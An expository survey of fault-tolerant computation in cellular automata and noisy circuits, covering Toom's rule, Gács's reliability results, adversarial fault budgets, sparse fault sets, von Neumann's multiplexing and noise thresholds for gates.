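# Reliable computation in cellular automata when an adversary corrupts cells

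## What does it mean for a machine of faulty cells to compute reliably?

A cellular automaton is a grid of identical small machines, called cells, that all change state together according to one fixed rule. Each cell has finitely many possible states, and its next state depends only on the present states of a few cells near it. John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam introduced the model in the 1940s to study biological systems. It is now a standard model in two other fields: physicists use it to represent matter with local interactions, and computer scientists use it to represent a computer spread out in space.

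The theory of reliable cellular automata concerns whether a cellular automaton can keep storing information and computing while its cells are being corrupted. The corruption may be random or chosen by an adversary within stated limits. In both cases, any cell can be corrupted. The automaton has no protected control unit or error-free memory, so the cells that repair the damage can themselves be corrupted.

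### Cells, neighbours and rules

On a line, the cells sit at the integers, and the usual neighbourhood of cell x is x − 1, x and x + 1. The rule is a function g of three states. If a cell is in state b, its left neighbour in state a and its right neighbour in state c, the cell's next state is g(a, b, c). Every cell uses the same g at every step. In *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom*, the computer scientist Peter Gács (2023) suggests thinking of such automata as a discrete counterpart of partial differential equations, which describe how heat or waves spread.

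The update is synchronous, so every cell computes its new state from the old states, and then all cells switch at once. A configuration is the state of all cells at one time. On a plane, each cell has two integer coordinates, and a common neighbourhood consists of the cell and its neighbours to the north, south, east and west. Finite grids usually wrap around, so a line closes into a ring and a square into a torus.

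Take a ring of fourteen cells with states 0 and 1, and let each cell adopt the majority among itself and its two neighbours. Three steps by hand:

```
time 0:  0 1 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 1 0 1 0 0
time 1:  0 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 0
time 2:  0 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
time 3:  0 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
```

The lone 1 near the left end has two 0s beside it and disappears in one step. The pattern 1 0 1 on the right shrinks to a single 1 and then disappears. The run of three 1s stays permanently, because even its end cells have two votes out of three. Any run of two or more 1s would also stay.

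### Computing by letting a rule run

The majority rule only makes cells match most of their neighbors, but other rules can compute. Gács's *Reliably computing cellular automata* defines computing with an automaton as writing a program and an input into the starting configuration, letting the rule run, and reading the output by an agreed convention. An automaton is universal if it can be programmed to compute every function that an algorithm can compute.

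Universal automata are easy to find. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a head with finitely many internal states that moves along a tape, reading and rewriting one symbol per step. A line of cells can simulate this machine if each cell holds one tape symbol and the cell at the head's position also holds the head's internal state. A three-neighbour rule can then carry out every move. Much simpler rules also suffice, such as Rule 110, which acts on a line of two-state cells. Under this rule, a 0 becomes 1 if its right neighbour is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) gives a compiler that turns any Turing machine and its tape into a starting row for Rule 110.

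The compiler here performs simulation. An automaton simulates another machine if an encoder translates the machine's starting state into a configuration of the automaton, and a decoder recovers the machine's later states from what the rule produces. Under this definition, a clever enough encoder could do the whole computation itself. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, therefore require the encoder and decoder to be computationally simpler than the computation credited to the automaton. They show that Rule 110 meets this requirement, because its encoding and decoding take polynomial time and the rule runs only polynomially slower than the machine it simulates.

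The theory of computation with faults assumes that encoding and decoding are fault-free, which raises the same worry that these steps could do part of the computation. Gács (1986) replies in *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata* that an outside observer needs them only to interpret the result. Inside the noisy grid, the information stays encoded, and the output of one computation can serve directly as the input of the next. His code also takes only linear time to compute, so encoding and decoding can do little of the computation.

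### Faults and errors

A machine of faulty cells computes reliably if it keeps errors rare even though nobody can prevent faults. A fault occurs when a cell's next state is not what the rule prescribes, or when an adversary gains control of that state. A cell is in error when its state differs from the state it would have had without any faults. Under the majority rule, errors can persist after faults stop. Suppose all cells start at 0. If one fault turns a single cell to 1, the rule corrects the error at the next step. If two faults turn neighbouring cells to 1 in the same step, each 1 keeps the other in the majority, and the errors persist even if no more faults occur. A fault can also remove an error by turning one of those two cells back to 0.

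The literature does not use these terms consistently. Gács's 1986 paper uses "error" for a fault and "deviation" for an error. *A Simple Three-Dimensional Real-Time Reliable Cellular Array* (Gács and Reif, 1988) uses "failure" and "deviation".

Most of the theory concerns transient faults, which spoil one update but leave the cell able to follow the rule afterwards. A permanent fault gives the adversary permanent control of the cell. Pippenger and McCann (2007), in *Fault Tolerance in Cellular Automata at High Fault Rates*, call this a manufacturing fault. Gács and Reif conceded that permanent faults might matter more in practice, but in 1988 nobody had studied them in the same generality. The results in the rest of this section are about transient faults.

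### Why every cell has to do its own repairs

The Turing machine, the usual starting point for questions about what computers can do, is a bad model for studying reliable computation with faulty cells because it leaves most of its data untouched on the tape for long stretches of time. If the tape has a billion cells and each decays with probability one in a million per step, about a thousand cells go bad in every step, while the head can repair only one. Pippenger and McCann conclude that a machine with one action per step cannot repair cells as fast as they fail.

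A reliable Turing machine does exist when faults are more limited. In *A reliable Turing machine*, Çapuni and Gács (2021) let faults corrupt only the head's new internal state, the symbol it writes, and its direction of movement, so tape that the head is not visiting is safe. But an occasional cluster of faults can still rewrite a long stretch of tape in the most damaging way and leave the head in the middle of it. The construction that handles this is about as complicated as the ones for cellular automata on a line.

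Keeping a second computer as a check does not help either. Gács (2018) points out in *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* that in a large machine, faults will almost certainly strike both copies between comparisons. Correction has to happen everywhere at once, so in a cellular automaton it must be part of the rule. The model suits the task because it has as many processors as memory cells, so doubling the memory doubles both the number of faults per step and the capacity for repair.

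### Remembering one bit

Such a machine must at least be able to store one bit. The bit can be encoded in the choice between two starting configurations, such as all 0s and all 1s. Let pᵢ(x, t) be the probability that cell x is in state i at time t when every cell starts in state i. Gács says that the automaton remembers its start if pᵢ(x, t) stays above 2/3, a conventional threshold, for both values of i, for every cell and at all times. Reading any one cell at any time then gives the wrong bit with probability less than 1/3.

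Two features of the criterion matter more than the figure. First, it applies to each cell separately, because a large grid is practically never free of errors. At a fault rate of one in a thousand, a grid of a million cells suffers about a thousand new faults in every step. Second, the fault rate is fixed, so the designer may require it to be small but not to fall as the grid grows.

No finite grid meets the criterion if it is noisy, meaning that every cell can pass to every state with positive probability, whatever the states of its neighbours. Suppose a grid has N two-state cells, each of which takes the wrong state with probability ε < 1/2, independently of the others. Each cell then takes any given state with probability at least ε, so the grid moves from any configuration to any other in one step with probability at least εᴺ. Since there are 2ᴺ configurations, the distributions reached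 from any two starting configurations overlap by at least (2ε)ᴺ after one step. Each further step multiplies the remaining difference by at most 1 − (2ε)ᴺ, so the difference goes to zero and the stored bit is eventually lost.

This may take a long time. For a ten-by-ten grid with ε = 0.01, the argument guarantees forgetting only after about 10¹⁷⁰ steps. In general, it shows that a bit can last at most a time exponential in the number of cells, a limit that Gács noted in 1986. This limit applies to every rule, so distinguishing a useful memory from a useless one requires considering larger and larger grids.

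### Infinite grids and relaxation time

The proof above fails on an infinite grid because εᴺ goes to zero, and some noisy automata there do keep their bit forever. A noisy automaton that loses its bit is usually ergodic, meaning that it converges to the same distribution from every initial configuration and so forgets where it started. Marsan, Sablik and Törmä (2025) use this definition in *A perturbed cellular automaton with two phase transitions for the ergodicity*. Gács calls the same property "mixing" and reserves "ergodic" for the possibly weaker condition that only one distribution stays unchanged under the dynamics, but he knew of no noisy automaton on an infinite grid that satisfies only the weaker condition.

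Non-ergodicity is a slightly weaker property than the ability to store useful information. For example, an automaton on a line could preserve only the difference between starting from 0101… and starting from 1010…. It would be non-ergodic, but the two histories would be the same up to a shift by one place, and a cell has no access to whether its own coordinate is even or odd. The known noisy non-ergodic automata preserve more than this kind of difference.

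For real machines, which are finite, we measure the relaxation time, after which the initial configuration can no longer be recovered from the present one. This time depends on how the same automaton behaves on an infinite grid. Under a nearest-neighbour rule, influence travels at most t cells in t steps, so for those t steps a cell on a ring of more than 2t + 1 cells behaves exactly as it would on an infinite line. If the initial configuration cannot be recovered from the infinite automaton at time t, it cannot be recovered from any large enough ring by then either, so adding cells does not extend the relaxation time beyond t.

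Under the three-cell majority rule, two neighbouring faults in one step are enough to make an island of errors that the rule cannot remove. If ε is the fault rate per update, this happens at a given place about once in 1/ε² steps, and Gács estimated that after roughly that long the row no longer resembles its initial state. At one fault per thousand updates, that is about a million steps, regardless of the row's length.

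A good memory stores information for longer as the system grows. Under Toom's rule, each cell on a two-dimensional grid takes the majority value among itself and its northern and eastern neighbours. If the fault rate is small enough, the relaxation time on an L × L torus exceeds 2 to the power cL for some positive constant c, so the guaranteed storage time grows exponentially with L. *Exploring the Landscape of Non-Equilibrium Memories with Neural Cellular Automata* (Pajouheshgar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) defines a rule as a robust memory if the time for which it preserves the majority state diverges with L throughout some range of noise strengths and biases.

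For any rule, we can ask whether the infinite automaton eventually loses all information about its initial state and, if it does not, how fast the relaxation time grows with size. Georgii Kurdyumov proved that the first question, ergodicity, is undecidable even for automata whose transition probabilities are all 0, 1/2 or 1. Less noise does not always improve memory either. Marsan and colleagues built an automaton that retains information about its initial state at one fault rate but loses it at all sufficiently low ones. For quantum memories, *Undecidable quantum storage* (Douglas and Mghirbi, 2026) constructs a single fixed circuit for which no algorithm can determine from the noise rate whether storage time grows without limit.

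### From one bit to any computation

One bit sounds like a poor substitute for a computer. Gács and Reif showed why it is most of the problem. Take any automaton A on a line, for instance a universal one, and replace each of its cells by a whole plane of cells that all carry the same state. The line becomes a stack of planes. Every step then has two parts:

1. Within each plane, every cell applies Toom's rule, which restores agreement among the copies.
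2. Across the planes, every cell applies A's rule to itself and to the cells at the same position in the two neighbouring planes.

In the second part, a fault can spread only to the same position in the neighboring planes. There it is again an isolated error among correct copies, and the next round of voting removes it. Voting also works with more than two states. A cell takes the value that at least two of its three voters share, and keeps its own if all three differ. The stack simulates each step of A in one step of its own.

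Now let A be the automaton in which every cell keeps its state forever. The planes no longer interact, and each is a memory holding one value. Gács and Reif advise their readers to study this case because the essential part of the general proof concerns it. Once the memory is proved reliable, proving that the computation is reliable takes almost no extra work.

The extra hardware needed is also modest. Suppose A uses S cells for T steps, and each plane is an L × L torus. A plane could lose its value on about S × T occasions, each with a probability of order 2 to the power −cL. To hold the total risk below δ, it is enough for L to grow in proportion to log(ST/δ), so the number of copies of each cell of A grows only as the square of that logarithm. A computation with a million cells and a trillion steps has ST = 10¹⁸, whose binary logarithm is about 60. Making the computation a thousand times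 longer raises the logarithm only to about 70.

Pippenger and McCann describe a four-dimensional version that uses Toom's rule in two dimensions and Conway's Game of Life, a universal two-state rule on the plane, in the other two. They conclude that remembering a bit is all that fault-tolerant computation requires.

This method needs extra dimensions to hold the copies. A line has no room for a plane of copies beside the computation, and no simple one-dimensional rule is known that preserves even one bit. The one-dimensional automata that do preserve a bit must carry information reliably over long distances and keep rebuilding the organisation that carries it. Gács observed that storing a bit in one dimension seems to require all the machinery of general reliable computation.

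## What limits can be put on an adversary who corrupts cells?

An adversary who may rewrite every cell at every step can defeat any rule. Every theorem about a reliable automaton therefore assumes a corruption budget, a limit on which cells the adversary may corrupt, how many, and when. Gács distinguishes limits on the set of faults itself from limits on the probabilities of a random process that produces the faults. The examples below use a torus of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, so a million cells update at every step. Unless stated otherwise, the fault rate is one in a thousand.

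### Isolated bursts

The strictest limit allows the adversary only small bursts of faults that stay far apart in space or time. Suppose that the faults in any window of 100 by 100 cells and 100 steps must all fit into a box of 3 by 3 cells and 3 steps. Inside the box the adversary may do anything. Every 100 steps, the grid divides into 100 such windows with at most 27 faults each, so there are at most 2,700 faults in 100 million updates. But the bursts may all happen at once, putting 900 faults into a single step. *A Turing Machine Resisting Isolated Bursts Of Faults* (Çapuni and Gács, 2018) sets a limit of this kind for a Turing machine. Each burst lasts at most β steps, and the required gap between bursts grows as β².

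Random noise eventually breaks such a limit, however low its rate. At one fault per billion updates, the whole grid averages one fault every thousand steps. About four million updates happen within 100 cells of a given fault during the 100 steps before it, so about one fault in 250 comes too close to an earlier one. The noise therefore breaks the limit about once every 250,000 steps.

### Independent faults

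Under the simplest random limit, each cell has a fault at each step with probability ε, independently of all other cells and steps, and its new state is drawn from a fixed probability distribution. The example grid nearly always has between 900 and 1,100 faults per step.

Some of these faults fall side by side. The grid has two million pairs of neighbouring cells, and both cells in a pair fail together with probability one in a million, so this happens to about two pairs at every step. A block of 2 by 2 cells fails about once in a million steps, and a block of 3 by 3 about once in 10²¹ steps. Clusters of every size will eventually occur, and a design for random noise has to account for all of them.

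### ε-bounded faults

Proofs of reliability rarely need full independence. Gács keeps only one consequence of it. Faults are ε-bounded if, for any k different cells x₁, …, xₖ, any step t, and any event H that concerns only the time before t,

P(x₁, …, xₖ all suffer faults at step t, given H) ≤ εᵏ.

The inequality does not restrict the new states, and the fault rate may differ from cell to cell and depend on everything that has happened so far. Gács suggests thinking of the result as the work of an "adversary" who is restrained only by these inequalities and tries to defeat whatever one wants to prove about the automaton. For automata whose cells update at random moments instead of all together, he gives the adversary less power, allowing only a one-time, permanent change of less than ε to each transition rate.

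On the example grid, an ε-bounded adversary could cause one fault in each row at every step, choosing the column at random for each row. Each cell then fails with probability 1/1,000. Two cells in the same row never fail together, while k cells in k different rows all fail together with probability 1/1,000ᵏ.

Faults may also come in patches. The automaton of Marsan and colleagues has a layer of counters that inject a fault into another layer whenever they reach zero, and neighbouring counters often reach zero at the same time. At a suitable noise rate, the chance that the counters of a set of n cells all inject faults together is at most (ε/2)ⁿ, whatever happened earlier in the other layer. This leaves the other half of ε for ordinary noise.

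Two variants of the condition appear in the literature. The stricter one, in Gács (1995), requires each cell to obey the rule with probability at least 1 − ε even given everything else, including the states that all other cells take at the same step. The adversary with one fault per row violates this condition because if the other 999 cells in a row obey the rule, the last is certain to fail.

The looser variant drops the conditioning on the past and requires only that the probability of faults at all of any n given points of space-time is at most εⁿ, where a point is a cell at a particular step. Gács takes this formulation from Andrei Toom, and Çapuni and Gács use it for their reliable Turing machine. The conditional inequality implies the looser condition, since the bounds can be multiplied step by step, but the looser condition does not imply the conditional inequality. For example, suppose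 a cell has one chance in a million of failing at both of two particular successive steps, and otherwise never fails. The looser condition allows this for ε = 1/1,000, because ε² is one in a million. The conditional inequality forbids it, because the first fault makes the second certain.

### Random places, chosen values

Pippenger and McCann let chance determine which cells the adversary controls. At each step, each cell comes under the adversary's control independently with probability ε. The adversary knows from the start which cells it will control at every step, and it may set each of them to any state or leave it alone. On the example grid, it controls about 1,000 cells per step.

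Pippenger and McCann trace the idea of an adversary who may decline to cause a fault to von Neumann, who had mentioned it for circuits. They give several reasons for preferring this model to purely random faults, one of which is that noise should not help the machine. Purely random faults provide coin tosses, and many randomised algorithms outperform the best known deterministic ones. A circuit with faults might therefore be smaller than any fault-free circuit for the same task, which would be interesting but would not be fault tolerance. An adversary who can withhold faults removes this benefit.

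Another reason to use the adversarial model is that it makes proofs easier, even though it is harsher. A common step in these proofs replaces a gate with a small circuit that computes the same function. Under purely random faults, this replacement may not be exact, because a gate's probability of error must be the same for all inputs, while the circuit's can depend on its inputs. The adversarial model only requires an upper bound on that probability, so the replacement is valid.

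Their last reason is that real components do not fail with exactly equal probabilities or completely independently. The adversarial model partly protects against departures from both assumptions, but it still assumes that the places where faults can occur are independent.

An adversary that knows the future makes the process awkward to analyse, because the next configuration no longer depends on the past alone. This knowledge does not help the adversary against a monotone rule, which is one where changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. If all cells start at 0, the adversary does best to set every available cell to 1, since an extra 1 never turns a later 1 into a 0. The adversary can then be replaced by a random process in which every fault writes a 1.

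### Permanent faults, quotas and single blows

The random budgets described so far apply to transient faults. In *Self-Correcting Two-Dimensional Arrays*, Gács (1989) lets a fault change a cell's state arbitrarily but calls the restriction to transient faults severe.

Permanent faults remove that restriction. Each cell is permanently faulty with probability β, independently of the others. With β = 1/1,000, the adversary controls the same 1,000 or so cells of the grid at every step. Transient faults at the same rate would have struck 63% of all cells after a thousand steps, but each only briefly. Pippenger and McCann also study permanent faults combined with transient faults at rate α. The adversary then controls a given cell at a given step with probability 1 − (1 − α)(1 − β), which is just under 1/500 when both rates are 1/1,000.

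A quota limits how many cells the adversary can corrupt per step but lets it choose which ones. With a quota of 1,000, the adversary can corrupt about as many cells per step as independent faults do on average, but it can concentrate them in a solid square of 31 by 31 cells or one complete row, and keep the same cells corrupted for as long as it wants. Independent faults fill a given square of that size with probability 10⁻²⁸⁸³ per step.

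Under the last budget, the adversary attacks only once, rewriting every cell in a region at the same moment. The region might be a square of 300 by 300 cells, or 9% of the grid. No faults occur afterwards. The region can't cover the whole grid if the stored data are to survive, because an adversary who rewrites every cell can produce the same configuration whichever bit the grid held before, and no rule can then recover the bit.

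### Which budgets contain which

One budget contains another if its adversary can do everything the other's adversary can. The table compares the example budgets on two kinds of concentrated damage: all cells of a given 10-by-10 block failing in one step, and a given cell failing ten steps in a row.

| Budget | Whole block in one step | One cell, ten steps in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated bursts | impossible | impossible |
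| Independent faults | probability 10⁻³⁰⁰ | probability 10⁻³⁰ |
| ε-bounded faults | at most 10⁻³⁰⁰ | at most 10⁻³⁰ |
| Random places, chosen values | at most 10⁻³⁰⁰ | at most 10⁻³⁰ |
| Permanent faults at random places | at most 10⁻³⁰⁰ | up to 1/1,000 |
| Quota of 1,000 cells per step | at will | at will |
| Single blow | at will, once | impossible |

Independent faults are a special case of the model with random places and chosen values, because the adversary can draw the new states at random. If the adversary cannot see the future, that model is in turn a special case of the ε-bounded one. This fails with foresight, because the adversary could corrupt a cell only when the same cell will be available again at the next step, and then one fault would guarantee another, violating the conditional inequality. The looser variant still holds, since faults occur only at the independently chosen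 places.

ε-bounded faults, for their part, go beyond random places. The adversary with one fault in every row has no counterpart there, because chance leaves a given row of 1,000 cells untouched in 37% of steps. Raising the rate would lower that figure but never bring it to zero, short of a rate of 1.

Isolated bursts and the random budgets are not comparable. Random noise produces clusters of faults that the isolation limit forbids, but an adversary with isolated bursts can corrupt a particular cell at a particular step with certainty, which an ε-bounded adversary can do only with probability ε. No ε-bounded budget with ε below 1 covers permanent faults, because a cell under permanent control can fail m times in a row with probability β for every m, while the bound εᵐ shrinks to zero as m grows. The combined budget of Pippenger and McCann has permanent faults and random places with chosen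 values as its two extreme cases.

Whether a quota covers another kind of fault depends on the size of the grid. Here a quota of 1,000 faults per step covers the isolated bursts, which never exceed 900. It does not cover independent faults, which exceed 1,000 in almost half of all steps but would exceed 1,200 in fewer than one step in a billion. On an infinite grid, random noise causes infinitely many faults at every step, so no finite quota covers it. If the quota stays fixed while a finite grid grows, the fraction of cells it allows to be corrupted shrinks toward zero.

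### Sparse fault sets

A designer would like to prove that a machine withstands every fault set of some definite kind, then use a separate probabilistic argument to show that random faults are of that kind. Requiring faults to occur in isolated bursts is too restrictive, because random noise violates that requirement. A designer can instead allow exceptions that are themselves isolated on a larger scale, then allow exceptions to that rule, and so on.

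Gács's lectures turn this into a procedure of repeated deletion. The distance between two faults is the largest of their differences in row, column and time. The first round deletes every fault that has no other fault at a distance of at least 9 but less than 100. The second round applies the same rule to the survivors alone, with distances of 900 and 10,000, and each later round multiplies both distances by 100 again. The fault set is sparse if every fault disappears in some round.

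The first round removes all the isolated bursts in the earlier example. Two single faults 50 steps apart remain after it because they are at a forbidden distance from each other. The second round removes them unless another remaining fault lies at a distance between 900 and 10,000 from them.

Durand, Romashchenko and Shen (2009), in *Fixed-point tile sets and their applications*, give a short proof that random sets of low enough rate are sparse with probability 1. Adapted to the distances above, it runs as follows:

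1. If a fault survives round n, some companion at a forbidden distance must have survived round n − 1 along with it.
2. Each of these two faults needed a companion of its own to survive round n − 1, at a distance about a hundred times smaller. Following this back to the original set gives 2ⁿ faults. They are all different, because the groups around two companions are too small to overlap.
3. A given pattern of 2ⁿ faults occurs with probability at most ε to the power 2ⁿ.
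4. The number of possible patterns is at most c to the power 2ⁿ, where c is about 8 × 10¹² for these distances.

The probability of surviving n rounds is therefore at most (cε)^(2ⁿ). For ε = 10⁻¹⁴, cε is 0.08, and the bound is below 10⁻³⁴ after five rounds.

The rate in this example is far below one in a thousand because the patterns are overcounted and the scales grow fast. *Restricted density classification in one dimension* (Taati, 2015) gives a higher threshold for a simpler case, in which errors are scattered once along a line of cells. If each burst must be separated from larger ones by at least k times its own length, a random set of errors is sparse whenever its density is below 1/(2k)². For k = 10, that is one cell in 400.

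Step 3 uses only the probability that given points are all faults, not independence, so the argument also covers ε-bounded faults, even in the looser variant. Çapuni and Gács state their lemma for that case. Seeing the future doesn't help the adversary here either because, as Taati notes, every subset of a sparse set is sparse. If the opportunities for faults are sparse, the faults are too, whichever opportunities the adversary declines.

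Durand and colleagues also require each point to lie near deleted bursts in only finitely many rounds. Without this requirement, a rule might remove every burst and still leave some cell unsettled forever, as the effects of ever larger bursts reach it from ever farther away. Random sets of low rate also meet this requirement with probability 1.

Neither low density nor sparseness implies the other. Durand and colleagues point to a grid of thin lines, which has low density but is not sparse. On the example torus, corrupting every hundredth row and column affects only 2% of the cells but cuts the rest into disconnected 99-by-99 squares. Conversely, Taati cites sparse sets that fill almost the whole line. Small bursts can sit in the gaps between large ones, and still smaller bursts in the gaps that remain, with each round filling a fixed share of the free space.

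If an adversary corrupts a finite region once, the resulting faults are sparse, since some round has a scale larger than the region. If the adversary makes one cell fail at every step, the faults are not sparse. They form an unbroken line through time, so each fault has others at every distance from it, and no round deletes it. An adversary limited to one cell per step can produce the same line of faults by corrupting the same cell every time.

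## How did von Neumann get reliable results from unreliable gates?

Von Neumann gave the first proof that unreliable parts can form a reliable machine. The proof was about circuits and assumed independent faults. He presented it in five lectures at the California Institute of Technology in January 1952, which appeared as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann, 1952).

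A circuit is a network of gates. Each gate reads a few bits and outputs one bit a moment later, and wires carry that bit to other gates. Each gate outputs the wrong bit with probability ε, independently of the others.

Without correction, these faults eventually erase any stored bit. If a gate stores a bit by feeding its output back into its input, the bit is still right after s steps with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ˢ. For ε = 0.005, that is 68% after 100 steps and 50.3% after 500. A long chain of gates loses its signal in the same way. If the answer comes out on a single wire, it is wrong with probability at least ε in any design, because the last gate can fail.

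### Three copies and a vote

Von Neumann's first remedy is to build the circuit three times and feed the three answers into a majority gate. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. At least two are wrong with probability

Θ = 3η²(1 − η) + η³ = 3η² − 2η³.

The majority gate then puts out a wrong bit in two cases: the vote is wrong and the gate works, or the vote is right and the gate fails. The new error probability is

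η′ = (1 − ε)Θ + ε(1 − Θ) = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

Repeated voting applies this formula again and again. Starting from η = 0.2, it gives:

| Rounds of voting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.01 | 0.200 | 0.112 | 0.044 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| ε = 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.262 | 0.302 | 0.331 | 0.354 |

The error settles where η′ = η. One solution is always η = ½, where the output carries no information. Dividing it out leaves a quadratic equation with the roots

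η = ½ (1 ± √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))).

For ε below 1/6, the smaller root is a stable error level of about ε + 3ε², and any starting error below ½ converges to it. At ε = 0.08, this level is about 10%. For ε of 1/6 or more, there is no such root, and every starting error drifts to ½. The threshold is 1/6 because the slope of the formula at η = ½ is 3(1 − 2ε)/2, and a small advantage over a coin toss grows from one vote to the next only if this slope exceeds 1, which means ε < 1/6.

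A circuit that only votes computes nothing, so von Neumann alternated votes with gates that do logical work. The three inputs to a working gate may rightly differ, and the only general bound on its error is ε + 3η. One vote followed by one working gate must not raise the error, which requires ε + 3η′ ≤ η, where η′ is the error after the vote. This has a solution below ½ only if ε is less than 0.0073, and at that limit the wires are wrong 6% of the time. More rounds of voting between working gates raise the limit on ε, to 0.09471 according to *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* (Hajek and Weller, 1991).

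The main problem is the number of gates. The three inputs to a vote must fail independently, so each needs its own copy of the circuit that precedes it. Each additional layer of the original circuit therefore triples the number of gates, and a circuit 160 gates deep needs about 3¹⁶⁰, or 2 × 10⁷⁶. Von Neumann estimated that this is somewhat more than the number of electrons in the universe.

### Bundles of wires

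Multiplexing avoids the explosion by letting the copies share earlier computations. Each wire of the original circuit becomes a bundle of N wires that should all carry the same bit. A bundle counts as 1 if at least a fraction 1 − Δ of its wires are on, as 0 if at most a fraction Δ are, and as a malfunction otherwise. Since a bundle also carries the final answer, the fault rate of a single last gate no longer limits the answer's reliability.

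Von Neumann replaced each gate of the original circuit with two stages. In the first, the executive stage, N copies of the gate run in parallel. The first copy takes the first wire of each input bundle, the second takes the second wire, and so on. This stage computes the gate's function but lets errors accumulate. For example, suppose a majority gate has three input bundles of five wires each. Two bundles should carry 0 but have one wrong wire each, and the third carries 1. The output should be 0, but two of its five wires can be wrong, because the two input errors may be in different positions.

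The restoring stage reduces the errors again. It splits each of the bundle's N wires into three branches, shuffles the 3N branches by a fixed permutation, and feeds three branches into each of N majority gates. If a fraction α of the wires is wrong and the gates work, a fraction of about 3α² − 2α³ is wrong afterwards. For example, this stage reduces the share of wrong wires from 7% to about 1.4%.

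The shuffle matters because the three branches of a wire always agree. If they all went to the same majority gate, the vote would compare a wire with itself. Von Neumann thought it "intuitively plausible" that most complicated permutations would work, and he suggested numbering the wires in binary and moving the last digit of each number to the front. He didn't prove that this works. He did show that without a shuffle, a bundle that feeds back into itself acts as N separate one-gate memories, each of which keeps its own mistakes, because each wire returns to the gate it came from.

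### How large must a bundle be?

For the statistics, von Neumann switched to the Sheffer stroke, now usually called NAND, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. NAND is universal, meaning that a circuit of NAND gates can compute any function of bits. If fractions x and y of the wires in two large bundles are on, a layer of faulty NAND gates turns on a fraction of about

(1 − ε) − (1 − 2ε)xy.

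A NAND gate that receives the same bit twice inverts it, so the restoring stage needs two layers. With the executive layer, that makes three layers of N gates, or 3N gates for each original gate.

The most favourable level is Δ = 0.07. The hardest case is two bundles that should both carry 1 but have only 93% of their wires on. At ε = 0.0107, the formula gives 14.3% of wires on after the executive layer, 96.9% after the first restoring layer and 6.98% after the second, just within the permitted 7%. At ε = 0.011, the second restoring layer leaves 7.08% on, and no bundle size can correct this. Von Neumann's threshold for the two-input gate is therefore ε = 1.07%.

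At ε = 0.005 the last figure is 5.2%, which leaves room for chance fluctuations. The relative size of these fluctuations shrinks as 1/√N, so the probability of a malfunction falls roughly exponentially with N. The figures in the middle column are from the lectures. Michael Godfrey added those on the right in his 2010 edition because a formula printed beside the original table is wrong.

| Wires per bundle | Malfunction probability, 1952 | Recalculated |
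|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻² | 3.0 × 10⁻² |
| 2,000 | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 3.1 × 10⁻³ |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 25,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ | 5.5 × 10⁻²³ |

Von Neumann applied the table to a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each acting every 5 microseconds, that should run for eight hours between errors. The tubes perform 1.4 × 10¹³ operations in that time, which requires bundles of 14,000 wires. Making the bundles 25% larger makes the machine 1,600 times more reliable. For a nervous system with 10¹³ units and one serious error in 10,000 years, he calculated a bundle size of 28,000. He judged bundles this large impractical for the technology of 1952, though not unreasonable for components as small as neurons.

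### How much noise can any circuit tolerate?

The figures 0.0073 and 0.0107 apply to particular constructions. Finding the highest fault rate any design can tolerate took several decades, and the answer is still incomplete for general circuits. Most exact results are about formulas, circuits where each gate's output goes to only one other gate.

*Reliable computation by formulas in the presence of noise* (Pippenger, 1988) gave the first proof that a fault rate ε below ½ can be too high for reliable computation. It showed that formulas of k-input gates cannot compute reliably if ε ≥ ½ − 1/(2k), and Tomás Feder soon extended this to all circuits. William Evans and Leonard Schulman then lowered the bound to ½ − 1/(2√k). *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) retraces their argument. A noisy gate passes on at most a fraction (1 − 2ε)²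 of the information its inputs carry about a given bit, and it has at most k inputs. If k(1 − 2ε)² is less than 1, the information shrinks toward zero as the circuit gets deeper.

For three-input formulas, the figure of 1/6 from the voting formula is the exact limit. Hajek and Weller proved this by reducing computation to memory:

1. A formula has at most 3ᴸ⁻¹ inputs to the gates in its last L − 1 layers. If its function depends on more variables than that, some variable must pass through at least L noisy gates.
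2. Fix all the other variables so that the output depends on this one alone. The formula then has to remember one bit through L gates.
3. When ε ≥ 1/6, no three-input gate preserves a bit better than the majority gate, and under repeated majority voting the error tends to ½.

Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, extended the result to every odd k. With C(n, m) for the number of ways to choose m things from n, the threshold is

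βₖ = ½ − 2ᵏ⁻² / (k · C(k − 1, (k − 1)/2)).

Two-input gates needed a different method because a two-input vote can tie. Evans and Pippenger (1995), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, found that the threshold for NAND formulas is (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.86%. Suppose a NAND gate receives two independent copies of a signal, each 1 with probability x. Its output is 1 with probability (1 − ε) − (1 − 2ε)x². Multiplying all probabilities by 1 − 2ε gives the map x → λ − x², with λ = (1 − ε)(1 − 2ε). A bit survives if the map can keep alternating between a high value and a low one, and this is possible exactly when λ > ¾. Solving (1 − ε)(1 − 2ε) = ¾ gives the threshold. Unger, in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, proved that no other choice of two-input gates tolerates more noise in a formula, and conjectured the same for circuits.

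| Inputs per gate | Exact limit for formulas | Known to be too much for any circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.9% | 14.6% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 21.1% |
| 5 | 23.3% | 27.6% |

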